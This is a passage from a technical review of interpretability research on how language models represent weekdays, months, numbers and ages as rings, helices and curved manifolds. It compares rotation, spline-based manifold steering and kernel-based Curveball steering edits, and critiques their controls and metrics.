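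Ordinary text makes the choice of centre harder. Gupta and colleagues took almost 50,000 web excerpts that end in a day of the week and recorded the layer 28 activation at that word. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. The seven activations for each excerpt formed a ring, and these rings had nearly the same orientation but different centres. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter to 0.23.

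These figures imply that a typical excerpt shifts the ring by about 0.6 radii (√(0.65² − 0.23²)). A rotation about the overall centre would also rotate this shift, so a one-day edit would miss by about 0.5 radii. A three-day edit would miss by about 1.2, which is more than the distance between neighbouring days. Writing in the target angle would erase the shift. Adding c_Thursday − c_Monday would preserve it, so this straight edit may work better here if the starting day is known. The shift may differ at the early layers where these edits work best, so anyone planning to use a rotation should measure it there first.

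### A ring or the projection of a simplex

Centroids for the seven days of the week that form a heptagon in a plot may be the corners of a six-dimensional simplex in the full activation space. Even a regular simplex, in which every pair of days is equally far apart, projects onto some plane as a regular heptagon in calendar order, and onto another as a heptagon in alphabetical order.

The flat ring and the regular simplex are two ends of a range. Suppose the distance between two days depends only on how many days separate them. Then the six dimensions divide into three planes, and day j lies at the following angles:

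| Plane | Radius | Angle of day j | Turn for one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | r₁ | 2πj/7 | 51° |
| second | r₂ | 4πj/7 | 103° |
| third | r₃ | 6πj/7 | 154° |

If r₂ and r₃ are zero, the days form a flat ring. If the three radii are equal, the days form a regular simplex, because the squared distance between two days k steps apart,

4[r₁² sin²(πk/7) + r₂² sin²(2πk/7) + r₃² sin²(3πk/7)],

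then equals 7r₁² for every k from 1 to 6.

"One day later" is thus a rotation on a simplex too, but it has to turn all three planes. Turning only the first leaves the coordinates in the other two at their Monday values. On a regular simplex with r₁ = 1, the edited activation would be 0.87 from Monday and 2.50 from Tuesday, so the edit would hardly have changed the day. The circular edit avoids this by setting the other planes to their average. Adding the full difference between centroids also avoids it.

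Real weekdays lie somewhere between the two extremes. Gupta and colleagues measured distances in the full activation space and found that the shortest closed path through the seven centroids follows the calendar. This is unlikely to be chance, since there are 360 possible closed paths, and the result rules out a regular simplex. Engels and colleagues found that the ring often fills the two directions of greatest variation. If all pairs of days were equally far apart, those directions wouldn't favour calendar order. But Gupta and colleagues treat the span of the centroids as six-dimensional, so the ring isn't perfectly flat. How much the second and third planes matter depends on r₂ and r₃ and on whether later layers use those planes.

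The success of the circular edit doesn't show whether later layers use the circular order of the days. A linear map can send the seven corners of a simplex to any seven points in a plane, so a circular probe with access to all six dimensions could fit the days in any order. The probe was limited to five principal components, but if those contained only differences between days, it could still account for, on average, five sixths of the variance of a randomly ordered ring. If later layers treated the days as corners of a regular simplex, writing in points from an alphabetical ring would work as well as writing in points from a calendar ring. A control with scrambled days would test this, but Engels and colleagues didn't include one among their three baselines.

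Engels and colleagues' statistical test for an irreducible feature has a similar limitation. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 ranked ninth of 1,000, but they calculated the scores from two-dimensional projections. A regular simplex is reducible by their definition, yet the projection that puts its vertices in calendar order is the same heptagon as a true ring's and would get the same score.

### What lies between two days

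If the days of the week lie on a continuous circle, the points between them should also correspond to something. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". When they projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the ordinary weekdays, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, as expected if the angle represents time continuously. In the autoencoder's clusters, "weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

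A simplex could also explain these positions. A word equally related to Saturday and Sunday would lie halfway along the straight edge between their corners. In the plane of the ring, that midpoint has the same angle as the midpoint of the arc and a radius only 10% smaller. The angle of "weekend" therefore doesn't show that the arc itself has meaning.

The size of the shifts is a better test. If noon on Monday lay at Monday's centroid and time moved steadily round the ring, midnight would lie about 26° away. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." for 22 clock hours. The shifts were in the expected direction, but none exceeded 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation among the average activations for different hours. The hour seems to have its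 own direction, almost perpendicular to the ring, which fits their earlier finding that moving along the ring barely changes the hour the model predicts.

They also measured how strongly a late layer (28 in the Llama and Mistral models, 42 in GPT-2 XL) responds to a small push along the ring at layer 2. The response was 3.7 times as strong between days as at the days themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. If the angle were a continuous coordinate, equal pushes should have roughly equal effects. In Llama, the output stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. An edit at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change, so a smooth response to a late edit doesn't establish that earlier layers represent the day continuously.

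The pattern shrank but remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday tokens from the output, so the scores of those tokens explain only part of it. They caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations a model normally produces. Still, the tests all indicate that the calendar order is real and that the gaps between days are mostly empty, so rotating by whole days has a clear meaning but rotating by half a day probably doesn't.

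### Numbers on a helix

Numbers allow a stricter test, because there are enough of them to leave some out of the fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the direction of greatest variation rises almost linearly with the number, and the activations also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and modelled the activation for a number n as

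h_n = C B(n),

where B(n) lists n itself and the cosine and sine of 2πn/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine quantities in the activation space. The result is a generalised helix, with four circles that share one linear term. The circle of period 2 is really a segment, because sin(πn) is zero for every whole number.

To add 3, an edit has to shift the linear term by 3 and turn each circle by 3/T of a full turn. For 14, this gives:

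| Part of the helix | At 14 | Change | At 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear term | 14 | +3 | 17 |
| period 2 | 0° | +180° | 180° |
| period 5 | 288° | +216° | 144° |
| period 10 | 144° | +108° | 252° |
| period 100 | 50.4° | +10.8° | 61.2° |

The changes are the same for every starting number, so an edit can compute the current coordinates from the activation with the pseudoinverse of C, change them as in the table, and write the difference back to the activation. The numbers should stay within 0 to 99, because GPT-J's activations jump at 100.

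A fixed vector can add 3 to the linear term but can't rotate the circles, because the vector needed to rotate a point depends on its starting angle. This matters less when adding 10, which takes the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 through whole turns (five, two and one) and so leaves each point where it started. Only the change in the linear term and a 36° turn of the period-100 circle remain. On this model of numbers, a fixed vector should work much better for "add 10" than for "add 3".

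Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by writing in whole numbers, not by shifting them. They ran the model on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted point for another number, a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they wrote in the full activation for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table gives the effect of each method in GPT-J at its best layer, as a percentage of the effect of the full activation:

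| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The percentages for remainders mean little, because even the full activation raised the logit by only 0.98 on that task, compared with at least 5.48 on every other task. For addition, the circles account for most of the helix's effect, since removing the linear term lowered it only from 86% to 82%. On three of the other tasks, the nine principal components did better than the helix, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

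The controls support the helix for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, where it outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect. The weekday circle lacks this kind of control. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. They also fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

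This is better evidence for a continuous curve than the phrases about early and late Monday, because the held-out values are ordinary inputs with known positions. But this evidence doesn't cover values between whole numbers. The fit gives no reliable direction for sin(πn), which is zero at every whole number and largest in magnitude halfway between them, so the position of 14.5 remains partly undetermined.

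The circles may exist because a line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A small error along the line can turn 57 into 58, while on the circle of period 10 these numbers lie 36° apart. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases. Such an answer has the right position on the three smaller circles and is wrong only in the linear term and on the largest circle.

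### From the day circle to the number circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add two numbers by combining their rotations, like turning the hand of a clock, though they couldn't isolate the computation itself. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a day or month. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. It doesn't answer "three days after Friday" by turning the weekday circle three steps.

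Part of the evidence comes from exchanging activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the final token's activation around layer 18 that holds the answer to "6+8=" and wrote it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February. When they wrote the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. These exchanges gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. They also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the model can't yet have reduced the sum to a position on a twelve-month circle.

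Feucht and colleagues also looked for the weekday and month circles directly. They found them at the word for the day or month across the layers, in agreement with Engels and colleagues. But at the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs at layer 18. At layer 18 they instead found number circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, for weekdays and months as well as for sums. Just 28 neurons in that layer do most of the addition. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

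These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the day at the start of the computation, but they mean that the right rotation depends on where the edit takes place. Turning the weekday circle at the word "Friday" changes the number that goes into the sum. At the final token in layer 18, an edit has to turn the number circles instead. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the same two sites in month, day and clock tasks but uses plain vector addition at both, adding one vector to an input token to change the question or to the final token to change the answer directly.

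Feucht and colleagues steered the number circles by writing in target angles. For each period T, two linear probes trained on addition estimate the sine and cosine of the current sum, ŝ and ĉ, and the radius is r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²). To change the sum to n′, the edit adds

(αr sin θ − ŝ)w_s + (αr cos θ − ĉ)w_c,

where θ = 2πn′/T, and w_s and w_c are the two probe directions, scaled to length 1. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits moved probability towards the intended answers in all the tasks, including those on which the probes had not trained.

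With α = 1, the formula is meant to keep the measured radius, as a rotation does. But Feucht and colleagues used α = 10 throughout, and they suggest that editing these circles alone may not fully override the model's later computation. The formula may also be part of the reason for the large α. Moving a distance x along a unit vector changes the probe's estimate by x times the length of the original probe vector. If that length is well below 1, the edit falls short of the target angle, and a larger α partly makes up for it. The pseudoinverse that Engels and colleagues used corrects for this length. Until someone repeats the experiment with that correction, it is unclear whether rotating the number circles at their natural size would be enough.

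## Steering along a fitted curve or surface

Rotation works only when the shape has a formula, as a circle or helix does. The letters of the alphabet or people's ages may lie along a curve that bends irregularly through dozens of dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the model's activations and steer by moving along it, a method they call manifold steering. They attribute the failures of ordinary steering to the assumption that activation space is flat, and they argue that the curve of activations and the curve of the model's outputs reflect the same underlying structure.

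### The algorithm

Their main experiments use four kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B. Three ask for the day, month or letter a given number of steps after another, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and the fourth asks how old Bob is if he is a given number of years older than Alice. They edit the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. The value of the concept is the answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count as Wednesday.

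The method has five steps:

1. Find the 64 principal components of the activations over all the prompts of a task, and describe each activation by its 64 coordinates.
2. Average the coordinates over all prompts with the same answer, which gives one centroid per value.
3. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate u. For letters and ages this is the position in the sequence. For days and months it is the angle in the plane of the first two components.
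4. Fit a cubic spline s(u) through the centroids in order.
5. To steer from u₀ to u₁, compute s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁) as t goes from 0 to 1, and write each point into the activation.

A cubic spline connects each pair of neighbouring centroids with a cubic polynomial, and adjacent polynomials have the same slope and second derivative where they meet. For days and months, the last polynomial joins the first in the same way. The curve passes through every centroid exactly, but no data constrain its smooth path between them.

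The method departs from a straight line at the fifth step. A quarter of the way from age 20 to age 60, the intrinsic coordinate is 30, so the edit writes in the centroid for age 30. A straight path would write in ¾c₂₀ + ¼c₆₀, which may not resemble the activation for any age.

Writing the point s(u) back is a form of subspace replacement, so the edit keeps the part of the prompt's activation outside the 64 components. For the straight baseline, Wurgaft and colleagues move along the line between two centroids and overwrite the whole activation. Neither method adds a vector to the prompt's activation, as steering usually does, although Wurgaft and colleagues treat the baseline as equivalent to the usual method. Gupta and colleagues use an additive version of the curved edit, h′ = h + s(u) − c_start, which keeps the prompt's offset from its centroid but requires knowing the starting value.

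### A curve of natural outputs

To judge the intermediate points, Wurgaft and colleagues first describe what the model normally outputs. They add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each value, such as "Monday" and "monday", and put the remaining probability into an "other" class. For weekdays, this reduces each output to eight numbers. They average these numbers over prompts with the same answer to get an output centroid for each day, then fit a spline through these output centroids, which they call the behaviour manifold. It is a closed loop in calendar order because the model gives more probability to days next to the right answer than to distant ones.

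They fit this spline to the square roots of the probabilities. The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q,

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

is then an ordinary distance up to a constant. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the model gives the right day 80% and its two neighbours 10% each. The output for Monday is then 0.66 from the output for Tuesday, 0.95 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. The distance can't exceed 1, so it barely shows that Thursday is further from Monday than Wednesday is. The distance along the curve shows this clearly.

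Because probabilities sum to 1, their square roots form a vector of length 1, which lies on a sphere. A spline fitted directly would cut through the inside of the sphere. For example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), whose squared coordinates sum to ½ instead of 1. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fit the spline in a flat plane that touches the sphere near the middle of the centroids, then wrap the result back onto the sphere.

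The energy score measures how far a steering path is from this curve. At each of 50 points along the path, the measure given earlier, −log Σ √(p_i q_i) (the Bhattacharyya distance), is computed between the model's output p and the nearest distribution q on the curve. The energy is the sum of these distances, averaged over 16 prompts. If the output is half Monday and half Thursday, its overlap with the 80% Monday output is √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63, and that point adds about 0.46 to the energy.

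"Natural" has a limited meaning here, because the distributions on the behaviour manifold between two centroids come from the spline, and the model may never produce them on its own.

### Curved paths against straight ones

Wurgaft and colleagues steered between all 42 ordered pairs of days and up to 50 pairs in each of the other tasks. The table gives the energies, and its last two columns convert them into a typical overlap per point, e^(−energy/50), where 1 means the output lies exactly on the behaviour manifold.

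| Task | Energy, curved | Energy, straight | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The curved path has about a third of the energy of the straight path in every task, and the differences are statistically clear. For days and months, though, both paths stay close to natural outputs on average. A third of the weekday pairs are neighbouring days, for which the two paths should nearly coincide, so the average probably understates the difference for longer moves. In the age task, the curved path gives much more natural outputs than the straight path, but they are still less natural than the straight path's outputs for weekdays.

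The example trajectories differ more visibly. Probability moves through the days in order along the curve but jumps between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes have more probability than any single day. This resembles the rise of fish between mammal and bird, since a straight path this close to the output roughly averages the logits of its ends. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a web article by the same researchers, has an interactive plot of both the jumps and the unrelated tokens.

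The jumps suggest that the centroids at layer 28 are arranged partly like the corners of a simplex. On a regular simplex, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday scores equally on those two days and lower on every other day, so the output switches directly from one to the other. A flat ring would not explain the jumps. In the idealised week, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the ring, but its angle still sweeps past Tuesday and Wednesday, and the softmax made those two days the most likely at the midpoint. The simplex explanation is tentative because the few remaining layers do more than take dot products.

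If the days are more like corners, the curved path may work mainly because it visits them in calendar order. A chain of straight segments through the same centroids would visit them in the same order, and on the ideal ring it stays within 0.10 of the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues don't compare the spline with such a chain, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the order and how much from the curvature.

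### Comparing distances

Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether distances between activations agree with distances in behaviour. They correlated the distance between pairs of points along the behaviour manifold with two distances between the corresponding activations, one along the fitted curve and one in a straight line.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
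|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric up to scale, meaning that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other.

Much of this agreement follows from the order of the values. The distance along a curve from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of 40 small steps, so distance grows with the age gap on both curves. If the lengths of the 90 steps between neighbouring ages varied by half their average, independently on each curve, the correlation would still be about 0.98. The measured 0.999 is higher, but it should be compared with 0.98 rather than zero.

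The straight-line figures are more informative. On a flat, evenly spaced ring, straight-line distances correlate at about 0.98 with distances round the ring. The 0.89 for weekdays is high but below what a flat circle would give, which again fits centroids that spread into further dimensions. The number circles may partly explain the very low 0.36 for ages. 20 and 30 coincide on all the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, while 20 and 25 coincide only on the circle with period 5, so 20 can be closer to 30 than to 25.

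Some alignment between the two geometries is to be expected at layer 28, because the activations come from the position where the model is about to answer, are grouped by that answer, and are only a few layers from the output. Goodfire calls the match striking because the two geometries "need not align at all".

### From outputs back to activations

The correspondence should also hold in reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 distributions spaced along the behaviour manifold between two values and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. They call the result the pullback path. The search adjusts ten control points of a spline within the first 32 components to minimise the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, averaged over 16 prompts. It starts from the straight line between the two centroids and does not use the fitted activation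 curve. Any bend towards that curve must therefore come from matching the target distributions on the behaviour manifold.

The pullback path bent towards the activation curve. The researchers measured this with an R² that equals 1 if every point of the path lies on the curve, and falls as the distances from the curve grow relative to the path's own spread. For weekdays, the pullback path scored 0.77 and the straight line scored 0.42. The scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, and 0.78 and 0.23 for letters. For ages they were 0.47 and 0.24, so the search recovered only part of the curve's shape.

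The measure is lenient in two ways. It counts only the directions in which the curve itself extends, so the path can deviate in other directions without penalty. It also compares each point on the path with the nearest point on the curve, even if that nearest point belongs to another value.

For three of the four tasks (months, letters and ages), Wurgaft and colleagues also added a small penalty on activations whose length differed from that of the centroids, to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". This implies that unusually long activations can also produce the target outputs, or something close to them. Natural outputs alone therefore don't determine the activation curve, consistent with the earlier point that an edit can produce the right output through an abnormal activation.

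### Three ways to measure length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the straight, curved and pullback routes as shortest paths under three different rules for measuring length. Each rule is a Riemannian metric, which assigns a matrix G(h) to every activation h. A small step dh from h has length √(dhᵀG(h)dh), and the length of a path is the sum of its steps. The shortest path therefore tends to avoid regions where G makes steps longer.

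| Metric | Formula | What makes a step long |
|---|---|---|
| flat | G = I | only its ordinary length |
| density | G = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β) | passing where natural activations are rare |
| pullback | G = JᵀgJ + εI | changing the model's output |

In the density metric, E(h) is an energy that is low where activations are common, so e^(−E(h)) acts as a density, and α and β set how much G can vary. If α = 0.99, β = 0.01, and the density is 1 on the ring of days and 0 elsewhere, then G is 1 on the ring and 100 off it, so every step off the ring is ten times as long. The straight route from Monday to Thursday goes from its ordinary length of 1.95 to about 19.5. The arc is 2.69 long under both metrics, so it is now the shorter route.

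This example assumes that activations fill the whole ring. If they instead form seven tight clusters with empty gaps, as Gupta and colleagues conclude, the route through Tuesday and Wednesday crosses three gaps totalling 2.60, while the direct route crosses one of 1.95. The direct route is then shorter under the density metric, unless the clusters are wide enough to fill much of the gaps. For a discrete concept, the density metric may therefore favour the straight line, while the spline follows the order of the days because it must pass through the centroids in the order of their angles.

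In the pullback metric, J is the matrix of rates at which each output probability changes as the activation changes, and g measures distance between outputs. If the outputs are square roots of probabilities, g is the identity matrix (up to a constant factor). A step's length is then the size of the change it causes in the output, plus a small amount from ε. The ε term gives steps that don't change the output a small length instead of zero, so if two routes produce the same outputs, the one that travels less far through activation space is shorter.

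Wurgaft and colleagues use the three formulas to organise their experiments, but they don't compute shortest paths from the last two. They use the spline in place of the density metric and the search over activations in place of the pullback metric.

### Surfaces with two coordinates

Some concepts need more than one intrinsic coordinate. Wurgaft and colleagues test this case with a task that Core Francisco Park and others introduced in 2025. They place arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", on the nodes of a grid and give the model a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring nodes. The model learns from the walk which words are neighbours and starts to predict them. Since the words get their positions only from the prompt, the geometry can't come from how often they occur together in training text.

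For a 5 × 5 grid, the 25 centroids lie on a dome-like surface. Wurgaft and colleagues fit it with a thin-plate spline, the surface that passes through all the centroids with the least total bending. Each of the 64 activation coordinates is a function of the grid position u = (u₁, u₂),

f(u) = a₀ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + Σ w_i r_i² log r_i,

where r_i is the distance on the grid from u to node i, and the constants are chosen to make the surface pass through the centroids. They also fit a 9 × 9 cylinder, in which one coordinate is an angle. There they copy every node one full turn forward and one full turn back, and drop the term that grows with the angle, so that the surface closes on itself.

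To steer from one end of a row to the other, the edit changes u₁ and holds u₂ fixed. The model's predictions then moved through the nodes in between without leaving the row, and the same worked for columns. Wurgaft and colleagues call this factored control. Straight paths again made the predictions jump. On both the grid and the cylinder, distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. The steering evidence is a set of trajectories averaged over five prompts, with no measure of how much the fixed coordinate drifted.

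In Llama 3.1 70B, the only other language model they tested, Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 70 and grouped the weekday prompts by whether the question added 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 or 16–20 days. Each group formed a ring, and together the rings formed a curved cylinder, with the number of days added as a second coordinate. Steering around a ring kept the days in order in the first three groups, and the answers were less certain in the groups with larger numbers. They suggest using the second coordinate to adjust the model's confidence, but this would require steering from one ring to another, and they steered only around the rings.

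The method also works in a small video model trained to predict the next frame of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car drives in a valley. The model's encodings of the car's position lie on a curve that nearly closes, because the wall at one end and the goal at the other have similar encodings. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. Steering along the straight line instead made the car blur and then suddenly appear at its destination.

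These frames are better evidence than the accompanying numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues compute the "output" in this experiment, a set of probabilities over positions, from the distances between an encoding and the average encoding for each position. The behaviour manifold is therefore a direct function of the activations, so searching for encodings that reproduce its points naturally leads back to the activation curve. The search results lie within 0.29 of that curve on average, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

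### How much of the gain comes from the curve

In the language experiments, the curved edit overwrites 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight edit overwrites everything. The curved path's lower energy could come partly from this preserved activation and not only from the path's shape.

The difference between the two ways of overwriting may not matter for weekdays and letters. These tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, so their activations can vary in at most 48 and 47 dimensions. If the components are computed from these prompts alone, they capture all of that variation, and both methods write nearly the same kind of activation. The methods could differ more for months and ages, which have 84 and 909 prompts.

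*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* reports a rerun of the four tasks, with the straight line and the spline both overwriting only 64 components. The energies are on a different scale from those above.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy, straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| energy, curved | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| endpoint gives the target as top answer | 29% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
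| probability of the target at the endpoint | 5% | 13% | 6% | 14% |

The curve has lost almost all of its advantage, and is now slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages. But neither edit steered well. For weekdays, the top token wasn't a day at about 95% of the points along both paths. With so much probability on other tokens, the choice of path could hardly affect the energy.

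The larger set of prompts may explain the weak steering. The rerun used 21 paraphrases of each weekday question, 1,029 prompts in all, so 64 components can no longer capture all the variation. The edit leaves the rest of the activation at its old value, which can work against the new answer. The rerun shows that the result depends on how much of the activation the edit replaces, so it is not a clean refutation.

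The same paper computes the pullback metric explicitly for weekdays by differentiating through the layers above the edit. The shortest path under that metric had an energy of 0.0085, and its endpoint gave the target day as the top answer in 76% of pairs. All the paths end at the same target, so the better result at the endpoint must come from replacing more of the activation, not from a better route. The paper does not test a straight line that replaces the whole activation, but names it as a follow-up. Since the search for the shortest path starts from a straight line, that comparison would also show how much of the low energy requires a curve.

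The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of weekday question. At the last token, the answer could not be decoded from the activation at layer 2, and decoding accuracy first passed 80% at layer 18. Steering along the curve of answers had no effect before layer 18, but by layer 31 it gave the intended day 83% of the time. Early edits at the word for the day produced a stepwise response, so together these results mean that the smooth transitions come from edits near the output.

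### What the method needs

Some edits don't need intermediate outputs, even where the curve gives better ones. Both paths end at the target's centroid, so someone who wants to turn a Monday answer into a Thursday answer can write the Thursday centroid in directly. Intermediate values can be written in the same way, since every day, month and age in these experiments has its own centroid. A curve would be more useful if it could supply values that nobody had measured. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on numbers left out of the fit, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves through every centroid.

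The method also needs labelled prompts for each value and knowledge of how the values are arranged. For days and months, the angle in the first two components gives their order, but someone still has to decide that the curve should form a closed loop. For letters, ages and the grid, the coordinates come directly from the task.

The energy score requires the next token to reveal the concept's value. This is largely true after a question about weekdays, where Gupta and colleagues found that the seven day tokens receive 74% of the probability. After sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." those tokens receive 2%, although the model has just read a day. In ordinary text, an edit to the day might affect the output only many tokens later, and a curve through next-token probabilities would miss that effect.

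Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They have not tested refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or persuasion, which people often want to steer. None of these behaviours has an agreed list of values to average over, or a set of single tokens for measuring the model's position. A model can refuse a request in many ways, and nobody has established whether those ways lie on a line, at the corners of a simplex or along a curve.

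## Curved steering when the concept's shape is not known in advance

Fitting a spline through centroids requires the concept's values to have an order. Weekdays and ages have one, but humour and corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or shut down the model) do not. For these, researchers usually have only two sets of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Several methods from 2026 learn from the data how the edit should vary with the activation. They often steer better than a fixed vector, and their designers tend to take this as evidence that the concept is curved. But a more flexible edit can also outperform a fixed vector when the concept is straight.

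### A straight step in a larger space

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel principal component analysis. This version of principal component analysis gives each activation extra coordinates before it looks for the directions of greatest variation. Raval and colleagues use the polynomial kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p,

with p equal to 2 or 3. For p = 2, the extra coordinates are the squares and pairwise products of the original ones. The equation of a circle, x₁² + x₂² = r², is linear in these coordinates, so a circle lies in a flat slice of the larger space. An activation of 2,048 numbers would need about 2.1 million such coordinates, but nobody has to write them out. The kernel gives the dot product of two enlarged vectors directly, and the analysis needs only dot products.

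The method, called Curveball steering, then works as follows:

1. Compute the kernel between all pairs of training activations, centre the resulting matrix, and keep the top 20 components. Let φ(h) be the 20 coordinates of activation h.
2. Average these coordinates over each of the two sets of examples, and let ẑ be the unit vector from the average without the behaviour to the average with it.
3. For each new token, shift φ(h) to φ(h) + αẑ.
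4. Map the shifted point back to an activation with an approximate inverse, ψ.
5. Add the residual h − ψ(φ(h)), which is the part of the activation that the 20 coordinates miss.

Together, the steps give

h′ = h + ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) − ψ(φ(h)).

At strength zero the two ψ terms cancel, so the activation stays the same even if ψ is a poor inverse. At other strengths, the vector added to h depends on h because φ and ψ are non-linear. If both were linear, the method would reduce to adding the same vector to every h.

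### Where the way back can fail

Most points in the larger space don't correspond to any activation. For example, if activations have a single coordinate x and the kernel has p = 2 and γ = 0.1, the enlarged vector is (0.45x, x²), leaving out a constant. The activations −1 and 1 become (−0.45, 1) and (0.45, 1), and their midpoint is (0, 1). No activation corresponds to this midpoint, because x = 0 would make x² = 0. The nearest points that do correspond to activations are those for x = −0.95 and x = 0.95, which are equally close. As the shifted point moves along the straight line through the midpoint, the nearest activation therefore jumps from −0.95 to 0.95.

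Raval and colleagues describe two approximate inverses. One, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, returns a weighted average of the training activations, giving more weight to those whose kernel coordinates are closer to the shifted point. The average can't leave the convex hull of the training activations, so increasing the steering strength eventually has no further effect.

This limit can be strong, for example when the training points form two tight clusters of equal size, centred on a₀ and a₁. The default bandwidth, the median distance between training points, is then the distance between the clusters. At a₀, the estimator gives the far cluster 61% as much weight as the near one and returns 0.62a₀ + 0.38a₁. After a shift by the full distance between the clusters, it returns 0.38a₀ + 0.62a₁. Adding the residual back leaves the activation only 24% of the way from a₀ to a₁. Even unlimited steering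 strength would move it only 62% of the way.

The other inverse, kernel ridge regression, learns to predict activations from their kernel coordinates. With a polynomial kernel, its output is a polynomial in α, so it can move an activation very far at strengths beyond those in the training data. Raval and colleagues say they used the Nadaraya–Watson estimator for synthetic data and ridge regression for language models. They also say they found the Nadaraya–Watson estimator more stable for steering, so it is unclear which inverse produced which result.

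The method also takes more computation than adding a vector. Each token requires one projection and two inverses, and each of these uses all n training activations. Raval and colleagues used up to about 2,000 activations. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, that is roughly 12 million multiplications per token, compared with about 2,000 for a fixed vector. This is only about 1% of the computation that a model with a billion parameters does per token.

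### Two measures of curvature

To show that activation spaces are curved, Raval and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then decode it. They found the shortest path between two codes, measuring each step by how much it changes the decoded activation, and divided the path's length by the straight-line distance between the codes. For four concepts, many of the 500 randomly chosen pairs gave ratios well above 1, which the researchers interpret as evidence against a linear geometry.

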